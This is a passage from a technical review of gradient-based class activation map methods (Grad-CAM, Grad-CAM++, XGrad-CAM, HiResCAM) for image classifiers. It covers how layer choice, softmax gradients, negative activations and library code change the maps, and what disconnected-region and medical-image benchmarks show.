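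Taking the phrase "last convolutional layer" literally is likely to cause problems. In ResNet-50, the output of the last convolution goes through normalisation, an addition and a ReLU before pooling. Software that reads the feature maps immediately after the convolution gets gradients that vary with position and activations that can be negative. XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a channel's activations, so if positive and negative values nearly cancel, that channel's weight can become very large. This may have happened in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, which names the "final convolutional layer" as its target and describes some XGrad-CAM maps as unstable.

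A comparison at an earlier layer is legitimate, but the result applies only to that layer, and the paper needs to identify it. Dekdegue and colleagues don't name the layer in their main text.

The Grad-CAM++ figures in both papers are also somewhat doubtful, since whatever separated the other two methods may have affected them too. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* also reports that XGrad-CAM raised confidence on 5.90% of 500 ResNet-50 pictures, which would be 29.5 pictures. The figure must come from a different number of pictures or from an average of several runs.

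### A controlled comparison on colonoscopy pictures

The most careful recent comparison of the three schemes is by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*. They trained EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt-Tiny three times each, from different random seeds, to recognise polyps in colonoscopy pictures. They then compared the maps from the final convolutional block with outlines of the polyps. Their main results come from one EfficientNet-B0 network and the 172 pictures that it scored at 0.90 or higher.

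The table includes HiResCAM and a control that always puts a bright spot in the centre of the picture. Brackets contain 95% intervals. The last row shows how much the first result varied when the test was repeated with all nine networks on the same 172 pictures.

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM | Centre spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest point outside the polyp | 50.6% (43.0–58.1) | 62.2% (55.2–69.2) | 54.7% (47.1–61.6) | 5.8% (2.3–9.3) | 47.1% (39.5–54.7) |
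| Overlap with the polyp | 0.219 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.350 | 0.283 |
| Range over nine networks | 10.5% to 93.0% | 13.4% to 98.3% | 20.3% to 59.9% | 2.3% to 65.7% | – |

Grad-CAM++ missed the polyp 11.6 percentage points more often than Grad-CAM (interval 5.2 to 18.6). The difference between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM was within the margin of error. None of the three did better than the centre spot, a baseline that doesn't use the image.

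These rankings are unstable. When Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco used all 1,000 outlined pictures instead of 172, XGrad-CAM missed least often (72.2%), followed by Grad-CAM (76.4%) and Grad-CAM++ (79.6%). Changing the network mattered far more than changing the weighting scheme. Grad-CAM's failure rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% across networks, so a result from a single trained network is weak evidence for any scheme.

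All three architectures normally pool their last features, and at the layer just before the pooling, HiResCAM, like XGrad-CAM, must agree with Grad-CAM. The gap between 5.8% and 50.6% must therefore come from using an earlier layer or from the code. EfficientNet-B0 has one more convolution between its last main block and the pooling, so "final convolutional block" could easily mean an earlier layer. If so, using the output of that extra convolution would make Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM identical.

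A map can also miss the polyp and still correctly show what the network relied on. Only 19 of the 721 polyp pictures used for training showed ordinary polyps, and the rest showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed. All 1,000 outlined pictures showed ordinary polyps, so the network may often have relied on something other than the polyp.

To test this, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco deleted the brightest 20% of each map and measured the fall in the class score. On the 172 pictures, the score fell by 0.80 for Grad-CAM, 0.67 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.52 for XGrad-CAM. Deleting random pixels of the same area lowered it by 1.91. On all 1,000 pictures, deleting the regions the three schemes highlighted raised the average score, while random deletion still lowered it.

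One possible reason is that random deletion damages texture all over the picture, whereas deletion guided by a heatmap usually removes one connected region. Whatever the reason, a fall in score after deletion doesn't prove that a heatmap found the right region. Fu and colleagues' masking test has no random control, so its scores are useful for comparing methods but not for judging whether any of them works well.

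*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) had similar difficulty measuring faithfulness. Across eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, correlations between heatmaps and the effects of hiding parts of the picture were close to zero, which the paper attributes to noise in the test. It did find a difference in stability, measured on 100 pictures as the largest change in a heatmap after a small change to the input. Grad-CAM++ was about as stable as Grad-CAM on networks that combine information locally, as convolutional networks do, but less stable on transformers in which every position can attend to every other.

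## How do the chosen score, the activation function and the code change the weights?

Two implementations of Grad-CAM can produce different heatmaps from the same network and picture. One may differentiate the class score and the other the softmax probability, or one may take the feature maps before a ReLU and the other after it. Grad-CAM++ implementations vary even more, because several libraries compute alphas that don't match the published formula.

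### Score, exponential or probability

Differentiating $\exp(S^c)$ instead of $S^c$ multiplies every gradient by $\exp(S^c)$. This multiplies Grad-CAM's and XGrad-CAM's weights by the same factor in every channel, so rescaling removes it. Grad-CAM++ already has the exponential built into its alphas. If a user passes $\exp(S^c)$ to a Grad-CAM++ program as the score, the gradient inside each alpha is also multiplied by $\exp(S^c)$. This has the same effect as raising $\lambda$ from 1 to $\exp(S^c)$, which is about 22,000 for a class score of 10.

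The softmax probability $p^c$ depends on every class. Let $g^{k,m}_{ij}$ be the gradient of class $m$'s score. Then

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c \left( g^{k,c}_{ij} - \sum_m p^m g^{k,m}_{ij} \right)$$

Using the softmax probability as the score instead of the logit changes the Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM weights in the same way, because both methods average gradients. A channel's new weight is its logit weight for the chosen class minus the probability-weighted average of its logit weights for all classes, multiplied by $p^c$. Rescaling the heatmap removes the factor $p^c$.

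Gradients of the class score show which features raise the score for "dog", while softmax gradients show which features favour "dog" over the other classes, mainly the most likely ones. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and "wolf" 0.019, the wolf score's gradients make up 95% of what is subtracted from the dog score's gradients, so features that dogs and wolves share largely cancel out.

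### A shift that changes the map but no prediction

In a pooled network, adding the same number to every class's classifier weight for a channel shifts all the class scores equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same for every picture. Grad-CAM's weight for that channel still changes.

This example uses the toy layer with a dog in the top left and a cat in the bottom right, and adds 2 to both classes' weights for the cat channel. The table leaves out the common factor $1/Z$.

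| | Classifier weights for "dog" | Classifier weights for "cat" | Class scores | Probability of "dog" | Grad-CAM weights for "dog" | Same, with softmax gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| After | 1, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.5 | 1, 2 | 0.25, −0.25 |

Before the shift, Grad-CAM's map for "dog" shows only the dog. After the shift, the map's brightest cell is the cat's, although the two networks give identical probabilities for any picture. XGrad-CAM matches Grad-CAM here, so it has the same problem, and Grad-CAM++ also gives the cat channel a positive weight after the shift. With softmax gradients, the shift appears in both terms of the formula and cancels. Cai's combined score adds the logarithm of the probability to the class score, so the shift cancels in the logarithm but remains in the class score.

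Ordinary training probably keeps this shift small. In gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, the updates to the different classes' weights for a channel add up to zero, so they leave the average over classes unchanged. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights, pulls that average toward zero. But a large shift could not be detected from the network's predictions.

### Maps from score differences

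Two papers from 2025 build maps from differences between class scores. For networks with two classes, *Divisive Decisions* subtracts the CAM for the wrong class from the CAM for the right one before rescaling, because the difference between the two scores decides the label. Rescaling first would discard the relative size of the two maps' values.

For any number of classes, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, replace $S^c$ in Grad-CAM's formula with $S^c$ minus a summary of the other classes' scores. They tried the mean, the maximum and a smooth maximum called log-sum-exp:

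$$\Delta^c = S^c - \log\left( \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{m \ne c} \exp(S^m) \right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This last version gives the same finished map as Grad-CAM with softmax gradients. $\Delta^c$ equals $\log\big(p^c/(1-p^c)\big)$ plus a constant, so its gradient is the softmax gradient divided by $p^c(1-p^c)$, which is the same number for every channel.

Piland and colleagues' comparison of the log-sum-exp version with ordinary Grad-CAM therefore also measures how much the choice of score matters. Across 5,000 ImageNet images, with maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between the two versions was 0.062 on DenseNet-121, 0.066 on ResNet-50, 0.085 on Inception-v3 and 0.006 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The ResNet-50 figure corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.26 per pixel. On the first three networks, changing the score made much less difference to Grad-CAM++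 (at most 0.005), perhaps because rival classes can remove a channel from its map but can't make the channel's weight negative. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it made slightly more difference to Grad-CAM++ (0.008) than to Grad-CAM.

Subtracting the mean of the other scores barely changed Grad-CAM's maps, with a difference below 0.001 on all four networks. One would expect this if the class weights average nearly zero.

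Piland and colleagues also argue that heatmaps based on score differences resist manipulation. They fine-tuned each network for one epoch to move its heatmaps to the picture's edges while keeping its accuracy, then measured how much the maps had changed. On ResNet-50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the version that subtracts the mean. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, however, that version's maps changed slightly more than Grad-CAM's (0.115 against 0.111).

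Inflating a single class score changes the differences between scores, contrary to Piland and colleagues' explanation. Only raising all the scores by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged. Such a shift can't fully explain the results either, because all three versions cancel it exactly, yet on DenseNet-121 the log-sum-exp and maximum versions changed slightly more than Grad-CAM did. Piland and colleagues also didn't test an attack aimed at the score differences.

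Softmax gradients have a numerical weakness that $\Delta^c$ avoids. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to 1. The computed gradient then loses the class's own term and keeps only the rival classes' terms, so the map is wrong rather than just faint. One reply in *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread about an all-zero map, suggested that a saturated output had left mostly negative gradients.

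### When activations can be negative

The XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ formulas behave well partly because a ReLU's output is never negative. Some newer networks use smooth activation functions that can output negative values. Swish, used in EfficientNet, has a minimum of about −0.28, and GELU, used in ConvNeXt, has a minimum of about −0.17. Feature maps in a ReLU network can also be negative if the software reads them before the ReLU.

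XGrad-CAM divides by a channel's summed activation, which can be close to zero or negative when some activations are negative. Suppose a channel has four positions with activations 3, −1, −1 and −0.9, followed by a ReLU, average pooling and a classifier weight of 1. Only the first activation passes the ReLU, so its gradient is 0.25 and the other gradients are zero. The table shows what happens when the last activation changes slightly.

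| Last activation | Summed activation | Grad-CAM weight | XGrad-CAM weight | XGrad-CAM's value at the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.0625 | −7.5 | −22.5 |

In both rows, the channel contributes 0.75 to the class score and XGrad-CAM's total for the channel is also 0.75, so you can't detect the error in the map by checking conservation. Reading the same channel after the ReLU gives a weight of 0.25 and a value of 0.75 at the first position, which is correct.

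The small constant that programs add to the denominator prevents division by exactly zero, but it doesn't help when the sum is small or negative. A constant of 0.0000001 barely changes a sum of 0.1, and adding it to a negative sum moves that sum closer to zero.

Negative activations don't affect a channel's XGrad-CAM weight when every gradient in the channel is the same, because the summed activation cancels out of the formula whatever its sign. XGrad-CAM should therefore still match Grad-CAM on EfficientNet and ConvNeXt if the software uses the maps that go straight into the pooling.

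In Grad-CAM++, the ReLU on the gradients keeps only positions with positive gradients. The alphas at these positions are no longer limited to 1/2 when the channel's activations add up to a negative number, because the denominator can then reach zero. With a gradient of 0.1, alpha is 50 if the activations add up to −19.8 and −50 if they add up to −20.2. Swish alone is unlikely to cause this at the last layer of a pooled network, because its outputs have a lower limit and the classifier weight would have to be above about 7. Activations taken before a ReLU have no such limit.

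### Differences between libraries

Fu and colleagues' script computes `np.sum(grads_val[0, :] * target, axis=(1, 2))`, where `target` holds the feature maps, and divides the result by `np.sum(target, axis=(1, 2)) + 1e-6`. They adapted the script from pytorch-grad-cam, which Gildenblat and contributors (2021) maintain under the title *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*. An apparently older copy of that library's XGrad-CAM file, uploaded by ChayanM in *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /xgrad_cam.py*, uses the same formula but adds 1e-7 instead of 1e-6. AiTLAS, a toolbox that adapts the library's code, computes the Grad-CAM weights with `np.mean(grads, axis=(2, 3))`.

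Captum, another PyTorch library, offers Grad-CAM but neither of the other two schemes. It also weights each channel by its mean gradient, using `torch.mean` over the positions of `layer_grad`, but it skips the final ReLU unless the user sets `relu_attributions=True`. The example in its documentation uses a model that returns probabilities and takes the output of a convolution before any activation function. Code copied from this example therefore uses softmax gradients and feature maps that can be negative.

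TorchCAM implements all three schemes. MONAI, for medical images, has Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The table shows the default behaviour.

| Library | Output it differentiates | Constant in the weight's denominator | ReLU on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiTLAS (Grad-CAM) | Model's output for its top class | None | Yes |
| Captum (Grad-CAM) | Whatever the supplied function returns | None | No |
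| TorchCAM | Scores the user passes in, documented as before softmax | 1e-8 for XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | Yes |
| MONAI | Model's output, assumed to be class scores | 1e-7 for Grad-CAM++ | Yes |

None of these programs checks whether the model ends in a softmax, so the same call can differentiate scores for one model and probabilities for another. ELI5, an older library, explicitly allows either in its documentation. MONAI's default rescaling maps the largest value to 0 and the smallest to 1, so the map will look inverted to a reader who expects the usual scale.

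The choice of layer also changes the weights. Gildenblat and contributors suggest `model.features[-1]` for VGG and DenseNet. In the standard PyTorch version of VGG-16, this layer is the max pooling after the last convolution, so the map has 7×7 cells instead of 14×14, and the gradients no longer include the zeros that max pooling creates. In DenseNet, it is a normalisation layer followed by a ReLU, which is the situation in which XGrad-CAM's denominator can fail.

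Lerma and Lucas found that some code called Grad-CAM keeps only positive gradients, which makes it Grad-CAM+. A related code sample by RaphaelMeudec (2019), *Guided Backpropagation at inference time with Tensorflow 2*, sets up two filters at the chosen layer, one for positive gradients and one for positive activations. Using both filters gives yet another weight, because Grad-CAM+ also counts positive gradients where the channel is inactive.

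### Several versions of Grad-CAM++

The published alpha multiplies each position's gradient by the channel's summed activation. MONAI instead multiplies each activation by its own cubed gradient and adds up the products, so every position in the channel shares one term:

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2 (g^k_{ij})^2 + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab} (g^k_{ab})^3}$$

MONAI's formula and the published one agree when all the gradients in a channel are equal. Otherwise, negative gradients at active positions can make MONAI's denominator negative at a position where the gradient is positive. The channel can then get a negative weight, which cannot happen with the published formula when the activations come from a ReLU.

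MONAI's constant can also lower alpha substantially when gradients are small, because the code adds it to squared gradients. Where the activation term is negligible, the constant lowers alpha from 0.5 to 0.48 for a gradient of 0.001 and to 0.08 for a gradient of 0.0001.

TorchCAM's code has the same shared term but seems never to apply it. The line that should divide by the denominator works on values selected with a mask. PyTorch copies such values, so the division changes only the copy. Each alpha stays equal to the squared gradient, and the weight becomes the sum of the cubed positive gradients.

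The code on the tf-keras-vis page *Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam_plus_plus* computes the published alphas, then divides them by their sum over the channel. In the example with objects covering 15, 4 and 2 positions, this division gives all three channels a weight of exactly 1, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted. But the sum includes alphas at negative gradients, which the closed form discards, so a huge alpha at one of those positions can shrink the channel's weight almost to zero.

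The earlier four-position example shows the effect. Positions 1 and 2 hold objects of the class, and positions 3 and 4 hold an object of another class.

| Version of Grad-CAM++ | Weights of P, Q and R | Finished map |
|---|---|---|
| Published closed form | 0.151, 0.077, 0.115 | 1, 0.63, 0.38, 0.38 |
| tf-keras-vis | 0.058, 0.024, 0.053 | 1, 0.71, 0.31, 0.31 |
| MONAI | 0.127, −0.071, 0.115 | 1, 0.71, 0, 0 |
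| TorchCAM | 0.126, 0.002, 0.027 | 1, 0.36, 0.01, 0.01 |

MONAI's version removes the wrong object completely. TorchCAM's version nearly removes it but also makes the second object much fainter. Neither result shows that the changed formula is better in general, because different gradients could give a useful channel a negative weight instead. A published score for "Grad-CAM++" may therefore not apply to the version a reader has installed.

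AUCMEDI, another medical library, uses TensorFlow to compute actual second and third derivatives of the model's output. TensorFlow sums all the first derivatives before differentiating again, so the result includes cross-derivatives that the general formula for alpha omits. The method can work only on a curved output, such as softmax, and not on the raw class scores of a ReLU network.

### What a paper should state

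To make a map reproducible, a paper needs to state:

- the network, its trained weights and how it prepares the picture;
- the exact layer, and whether the code reads it before or after normalisation, ReLU and pooling;
- the class, and whether the code differentiates its score, its probability or a score difference;
- the formula for the channel weight as the code computes it, with any added constant and any filter on the gradients;
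- whether a ReLU follows the weighted sum, and how the code rescales and enlarges the map;
- the library and its version.

Publishing the raw weighted sum as well would let readers redo the last steps. Papers that compare several schemes should also check that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM agree at the last layer of a pooled network. In Piland and colleagues' manipulation test on ResNet-50, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM both score 0.2165 but Grad-CAM scores 0.2318, and the paper does not explain the difference.

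## What can one weight per channel not show?

One weight per channel can't show that a feature affects the class score in one part of the picture but not in another. If a channel responds to dogs and has a positive weight, it brightens the map at every dog in the picture, including a dog that has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM all have this limit, and changing the formula for the weight can't remove it. HiResCAM avoids it by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, but has other problems.

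*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* gives an example in which a network compares two pictures by their pooled features, after a mask has set the left half of one picture's feature maps to zero. That half cannot affect the result, but Grad-CAM still highlights it because each channel's weight applies to the whole map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a similar blind spot into a trained classifier.

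### A classifier with a disconnected region

They removed the max pooling after VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so the first dense layer connected directly to the 14×14 feature maps. They then fixed every weight from the maps' bottom 9 rows at zero and trained the network on ImageNet.

The disconnected part of the picture is smaller than the disconnected part of the grid because the receptive fields of the top five rows of cells extend far down the picture. Only the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, can't affect the score. The network's top-1 accuracy was 66.5% and its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 71.5% and 90.4% without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop was small because ImageNet pictures are usually centred on their subject.

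They made two test sets of 100 pictures each, one picture per animal class. Every picture shows two animals of the same class, one in the disconnected strip. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet picture to the bottom of another. For the second, STACK-GEN, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of one animal stacked on another, then cropped them so the lower animal was mostly in the strip.

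The score is the norm of the heatmap within the strip (the square root of its summed squared values) as a percentage of the norm of the whole heatmap. A map with no heat in the strip scores 0.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
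| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

A uniform map would score 49 rather than 24, because the norm involves a square root. The strip was therefore dimmer on average than the rest of the map, but clearly not dark.

The gap of about one point between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM is too small to rank them, and it depends on how one averages. If the spreads are standard deviations, the strip's average share of the summed squared values on STACK-MIX was about 6.9% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for XGrad-CAM, which reverses their order. On STACK-GEN, the share was 6.0% for both.

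The scores also leave out much of the misplaced heat. The disconnected cells make up 64% of the grid, but the strip lies under only the lowest of them, so heat on the higher ones doesn't count.

### The theorem

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight a disconnected region before any training. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. The filter values and linear weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, except that the linear weights from the lower half of the grid are all zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected value of Grad-CAM's map at any position has a positive lower bound, unless the patch of picture beneath it is completely black. This bound is larger for brighter patches.

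The proof relies on Grad-CAM's weights depending only on the linear layer here, while the activations depend only on the filters. For any given filters, the weighted sum at a position is a normal random variable with mean zero. The final ReLU replaces its negative values with zero, so the average becomes positive.

The theorem shows only that a patch has the same expected brightness in either half, even though just one half can affect the score. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM favours the disconnected lower half, where a given spot is blank in about half of all such random networks.

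The same argument works for XGrad-CAM if at least one channel active at the spot is also active somewhere in the connected half. Its weights then also have a normal distribution with mean zero for any given filters. HiResCAM's value in the disconnected half is always zero.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer. They defend the single-layer restriction by noting that such classifiers have been common since ResNet. But ResNet is a pooled network, so none of its positions can be disconnected, and the theorem doesn't apply to that design.

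### Why XGrad-CAM did no better

One might have expected XGrad-CAM to do well in this experiment because it averages a channel's gradients in proportion to activation. Gradients in the disconnected rows are zero, so activation there lowers a channel's weight, and a channel active only there gets a weight of zero. Grad-CAM can give the same channel a positive weight because it counts gradients in the top rows, where the channel is inactive.

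Lowering a channel's weight doesn't help when the channel is active in both regions. Suppose a layer has two positions and only the first is connected. One channel responds to dogs and the other to collars, and both have a gradient of 0.5 at the first position and 0 at the second. The table gives the finished maps for "dog".

| Picture | Dog channel | Collar channel | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM |
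|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at both positions | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Dog at the first, collar at the second | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the top row, XGrad-CAM's weight for the dog channel drops from 0.5 to 0.25 when there is a second dog. Rescaling removes this change, and both dogs come out equally bright. In the bottom row, XGrad-CAM correctly leaves out the collar.

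Every picture in STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN resembles the top row, because both animals belong to the same class. This is probably the main reason XGrad-CAM did no better than Grad-CAM. The two methods might well have performed differently on pictures with an unrelated object in the strip, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test any.

More accurate weights wouldn't solve the problem either. Ablation-CAM measures the effect of removing each channel, and its scores were only slightly lower than Grad-CAM's.

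### Equal totals in different places

XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM give each channel the same total contribution to the map. HiResCAM's contribution from channel $k$ at one position is $g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, and XGrad-CAM's is $w_k A^k_{ij}$. Adding up XGrad-CAM's contributions over all positions gives

$$\sum_{i,j} w_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

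which is HiResCAM's total. The proof requires only that the channel's summed activation isn't zero.

The two methods therefore differ only in where they put each channel's total. At a single position, the difference is

$$w_k A^k_{ij} - g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} = (w_k - g^k_{ij})\, A^k_{ij}$$

These differences sum to zero over the channel. Compared with HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM gives lower values at active positions where the gradient is above the channel's weight and higher values at active positions where it is below. In the earlier four-position example, this moves 0.32 from the first object to the second.

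In the masked network, if 40% of a channel's activation lies in the disconnected rows, XGrad-CAM assigns those rows 40% of the channel's total, although the correct share is zero.

### HiResCAM's own limits

HiResCAM's score of 0 follows from its formula, because the gradients in the disconnected rows are zero. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the rest of HiResCAM's map is right.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues add that HiResCAM's enlarged map was blank over 61% of the picture, although only 24% was disconnected. The rest of the blank area can affect the score through the receptive fields of the top cells. HiResCAM correctly identified which grid cells mattered, but stretching the grid over the picture made this area look irrelevant.

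Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives each position's exact contribution to the score when a single dense layer follows the last feature maps. They give no such guarantee for networks with several dense layers, such as VGG-16.

People may still prefer Grad-CAM's maps. Draelos and Carin showed workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a network with a single dense layer, for which HiResCAM is exact. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with outlines of the objects, at 31.8% versus 29.1% on this network and 29.4% versus 28.9% on another.

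Draelos and Carin point out that neither result makes Grad-CAM's maps more accurate. Grad-CAM can cover more of an object because it spreads a channel's weight to places that contributed little.

### Other comparisons

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele ran a larger test with disconnected regions. They arranged four pictures in a 2×2 grid, passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of VGG-19 or ResNet-152, and gave each its own classifier. The top-left and bottom-right pictures belonged to the same class, but only the top-left one could affect the score they were explaining.

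Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all highlighted both pictures. Gradient times activation at the last layer, which is HiResCAM's map before its ReLU, stayed almost entirely within the correct quarter. Rao and colleagues did not test XGrad-CAM, but it should also highlight both pictures because the same channels are active in each.

The ResNet-152 result is consistent with the proof that Grad-CAM equals CAM on pooled networks, which applies when the gradients are equal across the whole grid. Here each classifier pooled only its own quarter of the grid, so the gradients were zero in the other three.

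Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared the methods on 859 brain scans with tumours and 1,401 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2012. Their main measure, lift, is the share of a map's heat that falls on the target divided by the target's share of the picture, so a uniform map scores 1. They also replaced the trained classifier's final weights with random ones and measured how strongly the new map correlated with the old one. A high correlation is bad because it means the map hardly depends on what the classifier learned.

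| Method | Lift, brain scans | Lift, VOC | Overlap with boxes, VOC | Correlation after randomising, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 1.53 | 37.8% | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 1.40 | 42.8% | 0.68 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.14 | 15.0% | 0.49 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 1.63 | 34.8% | 0.27 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 1.37 | 39.8% | 0.92 |

HiResCAM has the highest lift on both datasets and the lowest correlation. Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM weights each position separately, but it discards negative gradients, and its maps barely changed when the classifier was randomized. Weighting each position separately is therefore not enough to make a map depend on the class.

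XGrad-CAM's poor results are weak evidence about the method as Fu and colleagues designed it, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets and read the feature maps before the activation function, where values can be negative and XGrad-CAM's denominator can fail. They don't count the result on brain scans as evidence against the method.

Part of HiResCAM's lead may also come from reading the maps this early. Just before EfficientNet's pooling, it would have produced the same map as Grad-CAM. If only a ReLU lay between the two layers, the gradient at the earlier one would be $v^c_k / Z$ where the activation is positive and zero elsewhere. HiResCAM's product of gradient and activation would then reproduce CAM's map exactly, but Grad-CAM's averaged gradient would not. EfficientNet has normalisation and Swish there instead of a ReLU, so the match is only approximate.

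Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the layer, images and channel weights the same and multiplying the map by one spatial pattern estimated from the gradients. Lift rose from 1.87 to 2.19 on the brain scans and from 1.60 to 1.72 on VOC. Overlap with the VOC boxes fell from 37.2% to 29.0%, which they attribute to compact maps covering less of a large object.

In Cai's benchmark on VGG-16, however, HiResCAM did worse than XGrad-CAM. Its average drop (lower is better) was 25.07, against 20.42 for XGrad-CAM, with Grad-CAM in between. The two methods give the same total for each channel, so the 4.65-point gap must come from how they distribute that total across positions. HiResCAM's maps also highlighted less of the picture (27.9 against 31.0 on Cai's measure), which puts them at a disadvantage on average drop. Cai suggests another possible reason: gradients at single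 positions can be noisy, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the picture.
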